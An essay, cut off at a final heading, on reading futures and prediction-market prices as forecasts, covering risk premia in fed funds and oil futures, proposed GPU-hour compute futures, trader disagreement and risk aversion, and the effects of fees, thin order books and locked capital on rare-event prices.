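Fed funds futures settle against the monthly average of the overnight interest rate between US banks, which the Federal Reserve steers. Piazzesi and Swanson (2008), in *Futures Prices as Risk-Adjusted Forecasts of Monetary Policy*, compared the rates implied by these contracts with the actual rates from October 1988 to December 2005. The futures rate was too high on average, by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points for each month ahead. Six months ahead, the average error was about 0.3 points, more than the Federal Reserve's usual quarter-point move.

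The gap was larger when the economy was weak, so subtracting a constant 0.3 points would not have solved the problem. Employment growth and the spread between corporate and Treasury bond yields helped to predict the gap, which Piazzesi and Swanson interpreted as a risk premium that rises in bad times.

The sign of the gap does not fit that interpretation very well. Buyers of the contract gain when the interest rate ends up below the agreed one, and the Federal Reserve usually cuts rates in recessions. The contract therefore insures against recessions, so buyers should have been willing to lose money on average, but on average they gained. Fear of a slump with high inflation and rising rates could explain this, as could hedging by firms that lose money when short-term rates rise.

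Schmeling, Schrimpf and Steffensen (2022) offered a simpler explanation in *Monetary Policy Expectation Errors*. They used surveys to separate investors' expectations from the risk premium, and found that the premium was negligible. Most of the gap arose because investors repeatedly underestimated how sharply the Federal Reserve would cut rates in a downturn. If that is right, the equation at the start of the section holds with a premium near zero, but the price was still wrong on average for 17 years. The past gap would also be a worse guide to the next one, since investors can learn from their mistakes. However, the result depends on survey answers, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

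*What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2010) tested whether the futures price predicted the later price of oil better than assuming the price would not change. The test covered forecasts up to a year ahead from 1991 to early 2007, and squared the errors so that large misses counted most. The no-change forecast tended to be more accurate. Alquist and Kilian attributed this result to movements of the futures price around the current price, which they explained by the convenience yield. When people worry about running out of oil, they pay more to have it now, so the futures price falls relative to the current price even if nobody has become more confident that oil will be cheaper next year.

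A futures price that predicts worse than a no-change forecast doesn't necessarily contain a premium. In July 2008, oil and futures for the end of the year both cost more than $140 a barrel, but by the end of the year oil was below $50. The no-change forecast and the futures price both missed by around $100 because few people foresaw how far the financial crisis would go. A premium is the error that remains after averaging over many such surprises, so finding one takes a long record.

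Later studies tried to estimate the oil premium and subtract it. Hamilton and Wu (2014), in *Risk Premia in Crude Oil Futures Prices*, found that the average gain to buyers had become smaller but more volatile since 2005, consistent with the arrival of investment funds that hold commodity futures long term. Baumeister and Kilian, in *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices*, pointed out that each estimate of the premium implies a different market expectation. They proposed choosing the estimate that gives the most accurate forecast when subtracted from the futures price. This rule is sensible for oil because there are decades of prices to test the estimates against.

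### GPU rents and the contracts on them

AI developers train and run their models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), and many rent the chips by the GPU-hour, which is one hour on one chip. Like electricity, GPU-hours can't be stored, because an hour a chip spends idle can't be used later. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) adds two complications that electricity lacks. The chips become obsolete on a known schedule, and a company that has sold capacity in advance may fail before delivering it.

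A chip owner who expects a shortage in December can't save June's GPU-hours to sell then, so the price of next year's GPU-hours can differ from today's rent. The two are still partly linked, because developers can sometimes postpone a training run, and the price of a chip, which lasts for years, depends on rents across those years. A futures price for GPU-hours should therefore contain more information beyond today's price than an oil futures price does, along with whatever premium traders require.

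Settling a futures contract on computing power requires an agreed rental price, which is harder to produce than an oil price. The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026) reports that the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, launched in 2014 to trade spare computing power, didn't grow as hoped, partly because the processors of the time were too difficult to standardise. *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Kalshi prefers a separate contract for each type of chip. CME has made the same choice, with one contract for Nvidia's H100 chip and another for the newer B200.

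CME's contracts would settle against indexes published by Silicon Data. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, these indexes measure the hourly price of renting chips on demand, meaning without a long-term commitment, from "neoclouds". Neoclouds are specialised providers, unlike hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft). A rival company, Ornn, publishes an index that uses completed trades rather than advertised prices, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, one of Ornn's investors.

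The choice of data matters because, in the preliminary view given in the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), private two-party agreements carry most of the economic value in this market and are mostly undisclosed. Some published price series rely on rates that the chip owners set themselves, and the CFTC asked what would stop an owner from moving the index by changing a posted rate or by shifting capacity to or from a venue the index covers.

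CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of one contract at 730 GPU-hours, the number of hours in an average month, so a developer who needs 1,000 chips for a month would buy 1,000 contracts. Prices move in steps of one cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract. Contracts settle in cash, and traders could choose among the next 36 months at any time. If a developer buys at $4.80 and the contract settles at $5.50, the developer gains 70 cents per GPU-hour, or $511 per contract, which offsets the higher rent. Trading costs would be modest, since a non-member's fee of $5.50 per contract is less than a cent per GPU-hour.

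Suppose a trader has bought 10,000 contracts, so that each one-cent rise in the index is worth $73,000. If the index depends on a few thousand GPU-hours a day, the trader could rent 5,000 hours at a dollar above the going rate, for an extra $5,000, and earn that back many times over if the index rose by a cent at settlement. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026) reports that Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the regulator of this kind of manipulation. Bahou has a commercial interest, though, because Compute Desk has its own rental index and announced a competing futures plan with Nodal Exchange on 3 September (*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026). Silicon Data has an interest too, because the trading firm DRW backs it and also plans to trade the CME contracts.

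### The delay at the regulator

CME and Silicon Data announced their plan in May 2026. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced a plan with Ornn a week later, according to Willkie's *Great Question, Let's Break It Down* (2026). In August, CME and Silicon Data set 5 October as the first day of trading.

On 14 July Kalshi launched weekly and monthly contracts on the rental prices of Nvidia's A100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *Kalshi priced compute* (Smalera, 2026). They ran up to a year ahead and settled against Ornn's index. In August Terry Duffy, the head of CME, questioned why his exchange faced a long review when Kalshi already offered something similar, as Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*. On 15 September Albergotti and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price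 tracker* that the government had ordered Kalshi to withdraw the product on national security grounds, which undercut Duffy's comparison. By November 金融界 was listing Kalshi among the exchanges that had announced plans for such products.

In its request for comment, published on 21 August, the CFTC asked, among other things, whether it should allow trading in a contract whose settlement price comes from data it may be unable to observe or verify. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reports that on 21 September the agency extended its review of the CME contracts by 45 days, to 9 November, because they raised "novel or complex" issues. The request drew more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

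On 4 November CME agreed to a further 60 days, on the condition, 金融界 reports, that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract meanwhile. Trading therefore can't start before early 2027. Until then, CME's contracts have no price to interpret, and the direction of the premium has to be inferred from who would want to hedge.

### Which way the premium would run

A company that owns chips loses if rents fall, so it would sell futures. So would a lender that has accepted GPUs as loan collateral, a use that 정 (2026) mentions in *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*. An AI developer that rents chips loses if rents rise, so it would buy futures. Suppose the expected rent is $5.00 and speculators as a group will take on 1,000 contracts for each cent of average gain per GPU-hour.

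| Contracts that chip owners and lenders want to sell | Contracts that developers want to buy | Futures price |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 30,000 | $4.80 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | $5.00 |
| 30,000 | 50,000 | $5.20 |

Developers want to buy fewer contracts than the sellers want to sell, so speculators have to buy the remaining 20,000. They require an average profit of 20 cents per GPU-hour, or $146 per contract. The sellers therefore give up $7.3 million on average to get rid of their risk. About $2.9 million of that goes to speculators and $4.4 million to developers, who get paid to hedge because buyers are scarce. If buying exceeds selling by the same amount instead, the futures price rises 8%, from $4.80 to $5.20, even though nobody's forecast of the rent has changed.

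CME Group (2026) expects both kinds of hedger and names AI developers and hyperscalers among the companies that could lock in their costs. Smalera doubts that the largest AI companies need to do this, because they secured their computing power under long-term contracts years ago and hardly depend on the hourly rent. If so, the market would lack some of its largest potential buyers, and the futures price would be too low as a forecast.

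But each long-term lease also removes a seller, because it fixes the chip owner's income too. Hicks's argument seems to apply to the capacity that nobody has leased yet, including chips whose leases will run out. A chip owner with a five-year loan has to find a customer in year three at the market rent, while a developer can decide later how much to rent. Selling should therefore outweigh buying most in contracts two or three years ahead, if owners and lenders use them at all. They may not use them much, since the index could move differently from the rents they receive.

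In a shortage, the electricity model instead implies a futures price above the expected rent. Nobody can build a data centre in a few weeks, so rents could spike when demand nears capacity, and developers without long leases would then pay for protection. Suppose a shortage raises the expected rent from $5.00 to $5.50 and turns the premium from −20 to +20 cents. The futures price rises 19%, from $4.80 to $5.70, while the expected rent rises only 10%. A rule that responded to the futures price would overreact, because the premium rises along with the expected rent.

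Risks in the wider economy could push the price of GPU futures below or above the expected rent. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026), in *AI Premium*, find that investors earn a premium for exposure to AI, and that the premium extends beyond technology firms to consumer-facing and capital-heavy parts of the economy. If rents rise and fall with investors' wealth in AI booms and busts, buyers of GPU futures bear the same risk and will want a futures price below the expected rent. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* raises the possibility that the futures will tie the heavily indebted AI sector more closely to the financial system, which would strengthen this effect. But a war or an earthquake that stopped chip production would raise rents and lower share prices. Investors who feared that most would pay extra for GPU futures as insurance.

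A negative premium seems more likely in calm periods, mainly because chip owners and their lenders have long commitments to protect. This is a guess about a market that doesn't exist yet, and testing it with trading data will be slow. If the futures price misses the later rent by 30% in a typical year, distinguishing a 4% premium, like the 20 cents in the example, from luck would take about (2 × 30/4)² = 225 years of independent observations, while a 20% premium would take nine years. The 36 monthly contracts don't shorten the wait by much, because a single surprise affects many of them at once.

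### What a rent per GPU-hour leaves out

Even with no risk premium, a futures price would only be an average of possible rents. A price of $6.00 fits both a certain rent of $6.00 and a 90% chance of $5.50 with a 10% chance of $10.50. Someone worried about a sudden shortage needs to distinguish between these cases.

Event contracts at several thresholds can do this to some extent. In early December 2026 Macro Markets, a site that displays Polymarket's prices, showed these figures for the average H200 rent that month: 99% for above $5.00, 98% for $5.25, 91% for $5.50, 81% for $5.75 and 67% for $6.00. Read as probabilities, these prices imply an expected rent of at least $5.79, calculated by counting every outcome at the bottom of its range. If the outcomes above $6.00 average $6.50, the expected rent rises to about $6.13, and if they average $8.00, it rises to about $7.13. Estimating the chance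 of a real spike would require contracts with much higher thresholds.

A high rent can also result from either strong demand or short supply. The CFTC quotes the economist Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which says that the rent reflects the cost of chips, energy and data centres as well as the value of what people do with them. The rent may rise because AI systems have become more useful, in which case developers are using more computing power, or because a chip factory has shut down, in which case they are using less. *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, written for investors, treats the curve of future GPU rents as an indicator of whether the supply of computing power will outgrow demand. That is reasonable for investors in data centres, who care about the balance between the two, but a regulator can't tell from that balance how much AI development is going on.

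The rent and the quantity can move in opposite directions for years. Suppose one million chips rent for $5.00 an hour each, and two years later 2.5 million chips of the same type rent for $3.00. The rent has fallen by 40%, but the computing power in use is 2.5 times as large and total spending on it has risen by 50%.

New chips also make it harder to read H100 futures prices as forecasts of AI demand. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the time between generations at 18 to 24 months, so one or two newer chips would have overtaken the H100 by the last of CME's 36 monthly contracts. If a new chip rents for $9.00 an hour and does three times the work of an H100, few customers will pay more than $3.00 an hour for the H100. Later H100 contracts could therefore be priced lower because the chip is ageing, even during a boom in AI demand. The same paper estimates Nvidia's share of the market at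 more than 80% and argues that the company's pricing decisions largely determine what GPUs cost, so traders have to forecast those decisions as well as demand.

Rents are an even weaker guide to capabilities. In *AI Inference Hedging Infrastructure*, noblefx objects that the new indexes cover only the hourly cost of hardware, and that computing power isn't the same thing as intelligence. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of GPU-hours at the same rent. Laws that set thresholds by the operations or money spent on a model at least measure something about that model, whereas an hourly rent does not depend on how many hours any one developer uses. A company that trained a dangerous model on its own chips would pay no rent, so the training run would add no transaction to an index of neocloud prices.

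## Whether a price is the average belief when traders disagree

Even without a risk premium, a price can differ from the probability of an event because traders disagree about that probability. Someone who puts it at 5% can sell to someone who puts it at 30%, and both will accept any price in between. Premise 2 was that the price settles at the average of these beliefs, but whether it does depends on how much money each trader stakes when their belief differs from the price.

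### Traders who stake everything

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) presented the first formal analysis of this question. In the model, each trader has a fixed budget, cares only about expected profit and is too small to move the price. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than the price suggests spends the whole budget on Yes, and one who thinks it is less likely spends it all on No. At a price of 10 cents, someone who puts the chance at 11% therefore stakes as much as someone with the same budget who is certain the event will happen.

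Suppose the traders' budgets add up to $1 million, and a share s of that money is spent on Yes contracts at a price of p. That buys s/p million Yes contracts, and the rest of the money buys (1 − s)/(1 − p) million No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the two numbers must be equal, which happens only if s = p. At a price of 10 cents, 10% of the money belongs to people who think the event is more likely than 10%, and 90% belongs to people who think it is less likely. The price doesn't depend on how far their estimates are from 10%.

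If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, these are also shares of traders, so they limit the average belief. It is lowest when 90% of traders believe the event is impossible and the other 10% put the chance just above 10%, which gives an average of 1%. It is highest when 90% put the chance just below 10% and the other 10% are certain it will happen, which gives 9% + 10% = 19%. In general, the lower limit is p × p = p² and the upper limit is (1 − p)p + p = 2p − p², so a price of 60 cents is compatible with any average belief between 36% and 84%.

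Manski describes prices near zero or one as very informative about the average belief, because the range of possible averages is narrow there. The range is 18 percentage points wide at a price of 10 cents, compared with 48 at 60 cents. For rare events, though, the ratio of the upper limit to the lower matters more than the width. At a price of 1 cent, the average belief can be anywhere between 0.01% and 1.99%, so the upper limit is 199 times the lower.

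### Traders who stake more when they disagree more

Few people would bet their whole budget on a one-point disagreement. Gjerstad (*Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, 2004) and Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied to Manski's first draft with models of traders who dislike risk. In the simplest version, traders have logarithmic utility, so they value each doubling of their wealth equally.

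A trader with wealth w who buys x Yes contracts at price p ends up with w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it doesn't. If the trader's belief is q, the best x maximises

q ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xp).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where a negative x means buying No. The purchase is proportional both to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price. At 10 cents, a trader with $1,000 who believes 11% spends about $11 on Yes, and one who believes 20% spends about $111.

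Purchases of Yes and No have to match, so x adds up to zero across all traders. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Σw(q − p) = 0, or

p = Σwq / Σw.

The price is the average belief weighted by wealth. It equals the simple average if wealth and belief are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the price minus the simple average equals the covariance of belief and wealth divided by average wealth (He and Treich, 2017, *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*).

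### How much the logarithm matters

Relative risk aversion is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for logarithmic ones. Gjerstad calculated prices for values from 0.68 to 0.97, a range taken from an earlier empirical study. With moderately spread beliefs averaging between 30% and 70%, the price was always within 0.8 cents of the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and found that the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief, except with Manski's traders. The gap grew when they doubled the range. It was generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest for prices near zero or one dollar.

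A one-point gap is a third of a 3-cent price, and disagreement about a rare event can be much wider than 10 points. Suppose 90% of traders think an event has a 1% chance, the other 10% think it has a 40% chance, and all have the same wealth. The average belief is 4.9%. Solving the models for this case gives very different prices:

| Traders' attitude to risk | Price in cents |
|---|---|
| Indifferent, as in Manski's model (γ = 0) | 10.0 |
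| γ = 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 4.9 |
| γ = 3 | 2.1 |
| Exponential utility | 1.5 |

Among traders who believe an event has a 40% chance, bolder ones put almost all their money into a cheap contract and push its price up, while more cautious ones buy much less. Under exponential utility, the amount a trader stakes doesn't depend on wealth. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) shows that when such traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, the price settles at the geometric mean of their beliefs. A geometric mean gives low beliefs more weight than an ordinary average.

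He and Treich prove that when risk-averse traders have the same wealth and the same utility function, the logarithm is the only utility function for which the price equals the average belief however beliefs are distributed. The equality requires purchases to rise linearly with belief, which happens only with logarithmic utility. With other utility functions, the price can still equal the average belief in special cases, such as when beliefs are symmetric around 50%.

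If beliefs are symmetric around some other average, γ at least determines the direction of the error. When γ is below 1, a cheap contract costs more than the average belief, and when γ is above 1, it costs less. But this rule can fail when beliefs are asymmetric. In one of He and Treich's examples, γ is 0.5, three quarters of traders believe the probability is 10%, and the rest believe it is 90%. The average belief is 30%, so under the rule the price should be above 30 cents, but it is 27 cents.

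Even when traders agree on the probability of an event, its price can differ from that probability if the market also lists other outcomes on which they disagree. To adapt another of He and Treich's examples, suppose two traders with exponential utility both see a 5% chance of inflation above 4.1%. One gives an 85% chance to inflation below 4.0% and a 10% chance to inflation between 4.0% and 4.1%, and the other reverses those two numbers. The contract on inflation above 4.1% then costs 7.9 cents, because each trader expects to win the bet on the ordinary outcomes and so values extra money more in the rare one. If the market offered only Yes and No contracts on inflation above 4.1%, the Yes price would be 5 cents.

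### How people trade in practice

Wolfers and Zitzewitz tested their model against reported beliefs. Their largest dataset came from a free contest in which players gave a probability for every American football game over four seasons, with about 1,320 players per game. Prices on a real-money exchange were close to the average belief. Where the two differed, the price was further from 50 cents, which suggests high risk aversion, and a risk aversion (γ) of about 5 fitted best. When they compared option prices with a survey about the chance of a 10% rise in the stock market, a γ of 1 or 2 fitted best.

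This evidence counts against Manski's model of all-or-nothing traders, but we can learn little from it about rare events. The people who reported their beliefs weren't necessarily the ones who traded. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also dropped about 40% of the football contest's participants because they had often answered 0% or 100%, and the models' predictions differ mainly because of people with extreme beliefs.

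They also worked backwards from a price to the average belief for the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. For three smooth distributions of belief, the implied average was between 54% and 59%, even if traders behaved as Manski assumed. Manski's limits for the same price are 30% and 80%. These limits are correct, but the average reaches them only if the population is split into two extreme camps. Such a split is hard to imagine in a close election, but easier to imagine for an unprecedented catastrophe that some people consider impossible.

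All these calculations assume that wealth is unrelated to belief. A small share of users does most of the trading. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, found that 1% of Polymarket's wallets accounted for 79.2% of trading. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that 0.2% of Kalshi's users accounted for 78.7% of the volume in the month before the 2024 US election.

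These figures measure trading rather than wealth, and a large volume doesn't imply a strong opinion. Crane and Strumpf found that most of the heavy volume came from people who held both sides of a contract. A trader who buys at 60 cents and sells at 62 needs no view on who will win the election. In the models, everyone picks a side and holds that position until the result.

However, the direction of the bets varied with how often people traded. On the main presidential contracts, people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, while those with more than 5,000 trades put 64% on Donald Trump. If purchases are a guide to beliefs, the price gave much more weight to one group's opinion than a simple average would have. Traders' attitudes to risk presumably vary too, and He and Treich show that this can affect the price as much as differences in wealth. In their example, one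 trader believes the probability is 10% and another, who is three times as risk-averse, believes it is 90%. The price is 25 cents, not the 50 cents that would match their average belief. Fountain and Harrison (2011), in *What do prediction markets predict?*, conclude that markets can't be relied on to reveal any interesting statistic of beliefs.

### A low price that most participants think is wrong

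Suppose 1,000 people with $1,000 each put the chance of a catastrophe at 12%, nine funds with $1 million each put it at 2%, and all have logarithmic utility. The small traders own a tenth of the money, so the price is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 cents. The simple average of the 1,009 beliefs is 11.9%.

At 3 cents, each small trader spends about $93 on Yes, and each fund spends about $333,000 on No. Nobody is manipulating the price, and every participant can trade freely. The small traders would need nine times as much money just to raise the price to 7 cents.

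The price depends on traders' confidence as well as their wealth. Manski points out that traders may learn from the price, and shows that in the all-or-nothing model the price stays the same as long as nobody's belief crosses it. In the logarithmic model, the price moves if some traders learn more than others. Suppose the small traders take the low price as evidence and move their beliefs halfway towards it, while the funds ignore it. The small traders now stake half as much at any given price, as if they had half the wealth. The price falls to 2.5 cents and their belief to about 7%. To an outsider this could look like growing agreement, although nobody has learned anything about the catastrophe.

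### Whether the average belief is right

The price in this example is a poor guide to what most participants think, but it may still be a good forecast. If the funds have studied the risk and the true chance is 2%, the price of 3 cents is much closer than the simple average of 11.9%. If the small traders are right, the price is a quarter of what it should be. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because defenders of prediction markets claim that the price predicts well, and Manski didn't show that another way of combining opinions predicts better.

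*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) shows that if beliefs are independent and right on average, the error of the price shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of traders. It does not address biased or correlated beliefs. Having many traders also helps less when their beliefs are weighted unequally. If the 1,009 traders in the example made independent errors of similar size, averaging their beliefs by wealth would reduce the error only about as much as a simple average of 11 people's beliefs.

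On the other hand, the traders with the most influence on the price may know more. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, attributes these markets' accuracy to how traders acquire information and to the influence that wealth gives them. Someone with $1 million to invest has more reason to pay for research than someone with $1,000. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports that about 3% of 1.7 million accounts earned persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the outcome. However, the other accounts generated most of the trading volume, so heavy trading is not a reliable sign of knowledge.

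*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found evidence against giving large bets more weight. In Kalshi's political markets, larger positions were associated with prices further from the truth, but on Polymarket the difference was small and changed sign over time. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for accuracy comes from older markets that capped each trader's position, whereas in 2024 a French trader's $45 million bet temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket. Trump won, but a single result can't show whether the price was more accurate before or after the bet.

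Disagreement can also make the price slow to respond to news. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, show this for traders with limited budgets who start from different beliefs. In Manski's model, 10% of the money must be on Yes for a price of 10 cents, and 20% for a price of 20 cents. When alarming news arrives, the price can rise only if traders who were initially more sceptical buy Yes, so it rises less than it should. The effect is stronger when the initial beliefs are further apart.

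Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that the weights may improve over time, because accurate traders become richer. This is slow for rare events. If the true chance is 12%, funds that sell at 3 cents lose money on average, but five independent contracts of this kind would all settle in their favour 53% of the time. The funds would then be richer, and their mistaken belief would have more influence on the next price.

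## How thin markets hide the probability of rare events

In the models of disagreement, every trader can buy or sell any amount at the market price, at no cost. In practice, a trader who knows that a 5-cent contract has only a 1% chance of paying out may find few people to trade with, or may earn less from correcting the price than from a savings account. Premise 3 was that trading is cheap enough, and the market deep enough, for anyone who sees an error to correct it. For rare events, this premise can fail in several ways, and they don't all move the price in the same direction.

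### Measuring thinness

In a hypothetical order book for a contract on a rare event, the last trade was eleven days ago, at 4 cents.

| Standing offer | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Yes | 12 cents | 2,000 |
| Sell Yes | 9 cents | 500 |
| Sell Yes | 7 cents | 300 |
| Buy Yes | 3 cents | 400 |
| Buy Yes | 1 cent | 5,000 |

The bid-ask spread is 4 cents, which would be modest on a 50-cent contract, but here it makes the ask more than twice the bid. Depth is the number of contracts on offer near the best price, here 300 contracts worth $21. Price impact is how far the price moves when someone trades a given amount. Buying the first 800 contracts costs $66 and raises the lowest offer to 12 cents. The fourth measure is the time since the last trade, which matters whenever a website shows that trade's price as the current one.

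Someone could quote the probability from this order book as 3% (the bid), 4% (the last trade), 5% (the midpoint) or 7% (the ask). After the $66 purchase, buying one more contract would move the last trade price to 12 cents.

### The minimum price and the fees

If prices move in steps of one cent, the lowest possible price is 1 cent. An event with a 0.1% chance then trades at ten times its probability or doesn't trade at all, and its chance could rise to 0.8% without moving the price. Kalshi now uses one-cent steps throughout in some markets and allows steps of 0.1 cents below 10 cents and above 90 in others. Its newer price grids go down to 0.01 cents near the ends of the range. Smaller steps help only if somebody is willing to use them, and a trader who sells Yes at 0.1 cents puts up 99.9 cents to earn 0.1 cents.

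Fees work differently depending on whether they shrink with the price. In a 2022 filing, Kalshi gave its general trading fee for C contracts at a price of P dollars as

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent.

One hundred contracts at 1 cent cost $1 plus a 7-cent fee. A single contract costs 1 cent plus a 1-cent fee, because the fee is rounded up. Polymarket's *Fees* gives the same formula with much finer rounding and rates that depend on the subject, such as 0.04 for technology and 0.07 for cryptocurrency. Polymarket charges no fee on geopolitical contracts, and it never charges makers, the traders whose standing offers other people accept.

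A flat fee takes a larger share of the stake on cheap contracts. Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract, according to InGame (2026), a site that compares the fees of US platforms. At a price of 5 cents, a Robinhood customer pays 7 cents for Yes or 97 cents for No, and so gains on average only if the chance of the event is above 7% or below 3%. At a price of 2 cents or less, No costs at least a dollar, which is the most it can pay out, so no customer can profit from betting against an overpriced long shot. Kalshi used to charge makers in some markets a flat quarter of a cent per contract, which InGame notes was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract. It has since replaced this with a smaller version of its general fee formula.

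*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models how fees change prices. The model's traders have logarithmic utility and beliefs that are right on average, so without fees the price equals the true probability. A flat fee of 1 cent keeps out everyone whose belief is within a cent of the price, who in this model are the traders with the most accurate beliefs. It also reduces demand more for the cheaper side of the bet, because a cent adds proportionally more to a lower price. The least likely events are therefore priced about 15% below their true probability, compared with about 3% under Kalshi's fee formula.

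With the flat fee, buyers of long shots in this model still lose about a quarter of their money on the cheapest contracts, even though the price before fees is less than the contracts are worth. Heavy losses among these buyers therefore don't prove that the price overstated the probability. The direction of the error also depends on how the fee is designed. Whelan describes a fee that resembles Kalshi's formula but applies only to winnings, and it pushes the prices of unlikely outcomes above their true probabilities.

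### Capital that waits for the answer

The buyer of a No contract at 95 cents has to leave that money on the exchange until the contract settles. Suppose settlement is two years away, the exchange pays no interest, and a bank pays 4% a year. A dollar in the bank becomes 1.04² = $1.0816. Call this growth R. A risk-neutral trader who knows that the true probability is p, and who holds the contract until settlement, will

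- buy Yes at price q only if p > qR
- buy No only if 1 − p > (1 − q)R.

Neither condition holds when the price is between p/R and 1 − (1 − p)/R. For an event with a 1% chance, these limits are 0.01/1.0816 = 0.9 cents and 1 − 0.99/1.0816 = 8.5 cents. At a price of 8 cents, the trader knows that Yes costs eight times what it should. But No costs 92 cents and pays 99 cents on average, while the same 92 cents would grow to 99.5 cents in the bank, so the trader does better by leaving the price alone.

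A 5-cent quote is compatible with any probability from 0 to 5.4%. If the probability were higher, traders could expect to profit by buying Yes. No probability would make buying No worthwhile at that price, because 95 cents in the bank grows to $1.03, more than the contract can pay. Even an event known to be impossible could be quoted at up to 7.5 cents, since 1 − 1/1.0816 = 0.075.

Several platforms now pay a return on this money. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays a "Holding Reward" of 4%, but only in eligible markets. According to an older page of its documentation, the reward is meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate". That page lists thirteen eligible events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. Under that list, a two-year contract on anything else would have earned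 nothing.

If the exchange pays interest, R becomes what a dollar would grow to elsewhere divided by what it would grow to on the exchange. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Time to settlement | Return available elsewhere | Interest on the exchange | Possible quotes for a 1% event | Probabilities that fit a 5-cent quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | none | 1.0–1.3 cents | 4.7–5.0% |
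| 1 year | 4% | none | 1.0–4.8 cents | 1.2–5.2% |
| 2 years | 4% | none | 0.9–8.5 cents | 0–5.4% |
| 2 years | 4% | 3.5% | 1.0–1.9 cents | 4.1–5.0% |
| 2 years | 4% | 4% | 1.0 cents | 5.0% |
| 2 years | 10% | 3.5% | 0.9–12.4 cents | 0–5.6% |

Interest at Kalshi's rate removes most of the range for someone whose alternative is a bank account, but much less of it for an investment fund that expects to earn 10% a year, as the last row shows. The figures are approximate because Kalshi calculates interest on the last traded price of a position, and both exchanges can change the rate at any time. Kalshi paid 4.05% when it introduced interest on positions.

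A trader doesn't have to wait for settlement if other people correct the price earlier. Someone who buys No at 92 cents and sells it at 98 cents a month later makes an excellent return. But this requires other traders to push the Yes price down, and the same calculation applies to them. The calculation is therefore most reliable for obscure contracts, where nobody can count on finding a buyer later.

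### The same event at two prices

Locked capital also allows the same event to trade at different prices on different exchanges. Suppose Yes costs 5 cents on one exchange and 8 cents on another. A trader can buy Yes on the first and No on the second for 5 + 92 = 97 cents, and will receive $1 whatever happens. The 3.1% gain is certain, but over two years it amounts to only about 1.5% a year. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchanges pay no interest, the gap must exceed about 7.5 cents before closing it is worthwhile.

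Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, measured such price gaps between platforms. They used language models to match more than 100,000 events across ten platforms and found that about 6% were related to a contract listed elsewhere, either because both covered the same question or because one outcome implied the other. They then calculated the cost of buying offsetting positions on two platforms. Even in the most heavily traded cases, prices were typically 2–4% away from the break-even level after trading costs.

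The 2024 US presidential election was the most heavily traded of these events. Before the television networks called the result, the prices for Donald Trump on Polymarket and Kalshi differed by about 3 cents on average and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. The contracts differed slightly, since Polymarket paid out on the networks' calls and Kalshi on the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes also point to partly separate groups of traders and to the money traders have to keep on both exchanges. Differences of opinion seem a less likely cause, because everyone could see both prices and the same news.

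Few traders were closing the gaps. Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who started in 2022 and always put their money into the matched pair with the highest return, holding it until settlement. After estimated trading costs, the trader would have gained 1,219% over 800 days with only 15 trades. The actual profit might have been much smaller, because large orders can move the price in the less active markets. The same problem would have deterred a fund with millions to invest, which helps explain why the gaps lasted.

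A 3-cent gap between platforms makes little difference to the forecast for an election contract at 60 cents, but for a rare event it could mean 2% on one platform and 5% on the other. Averaging the two prices wouldn't help if both were too high because traders' money is tied up until the contracts settle.

### Old trades and capped stakes

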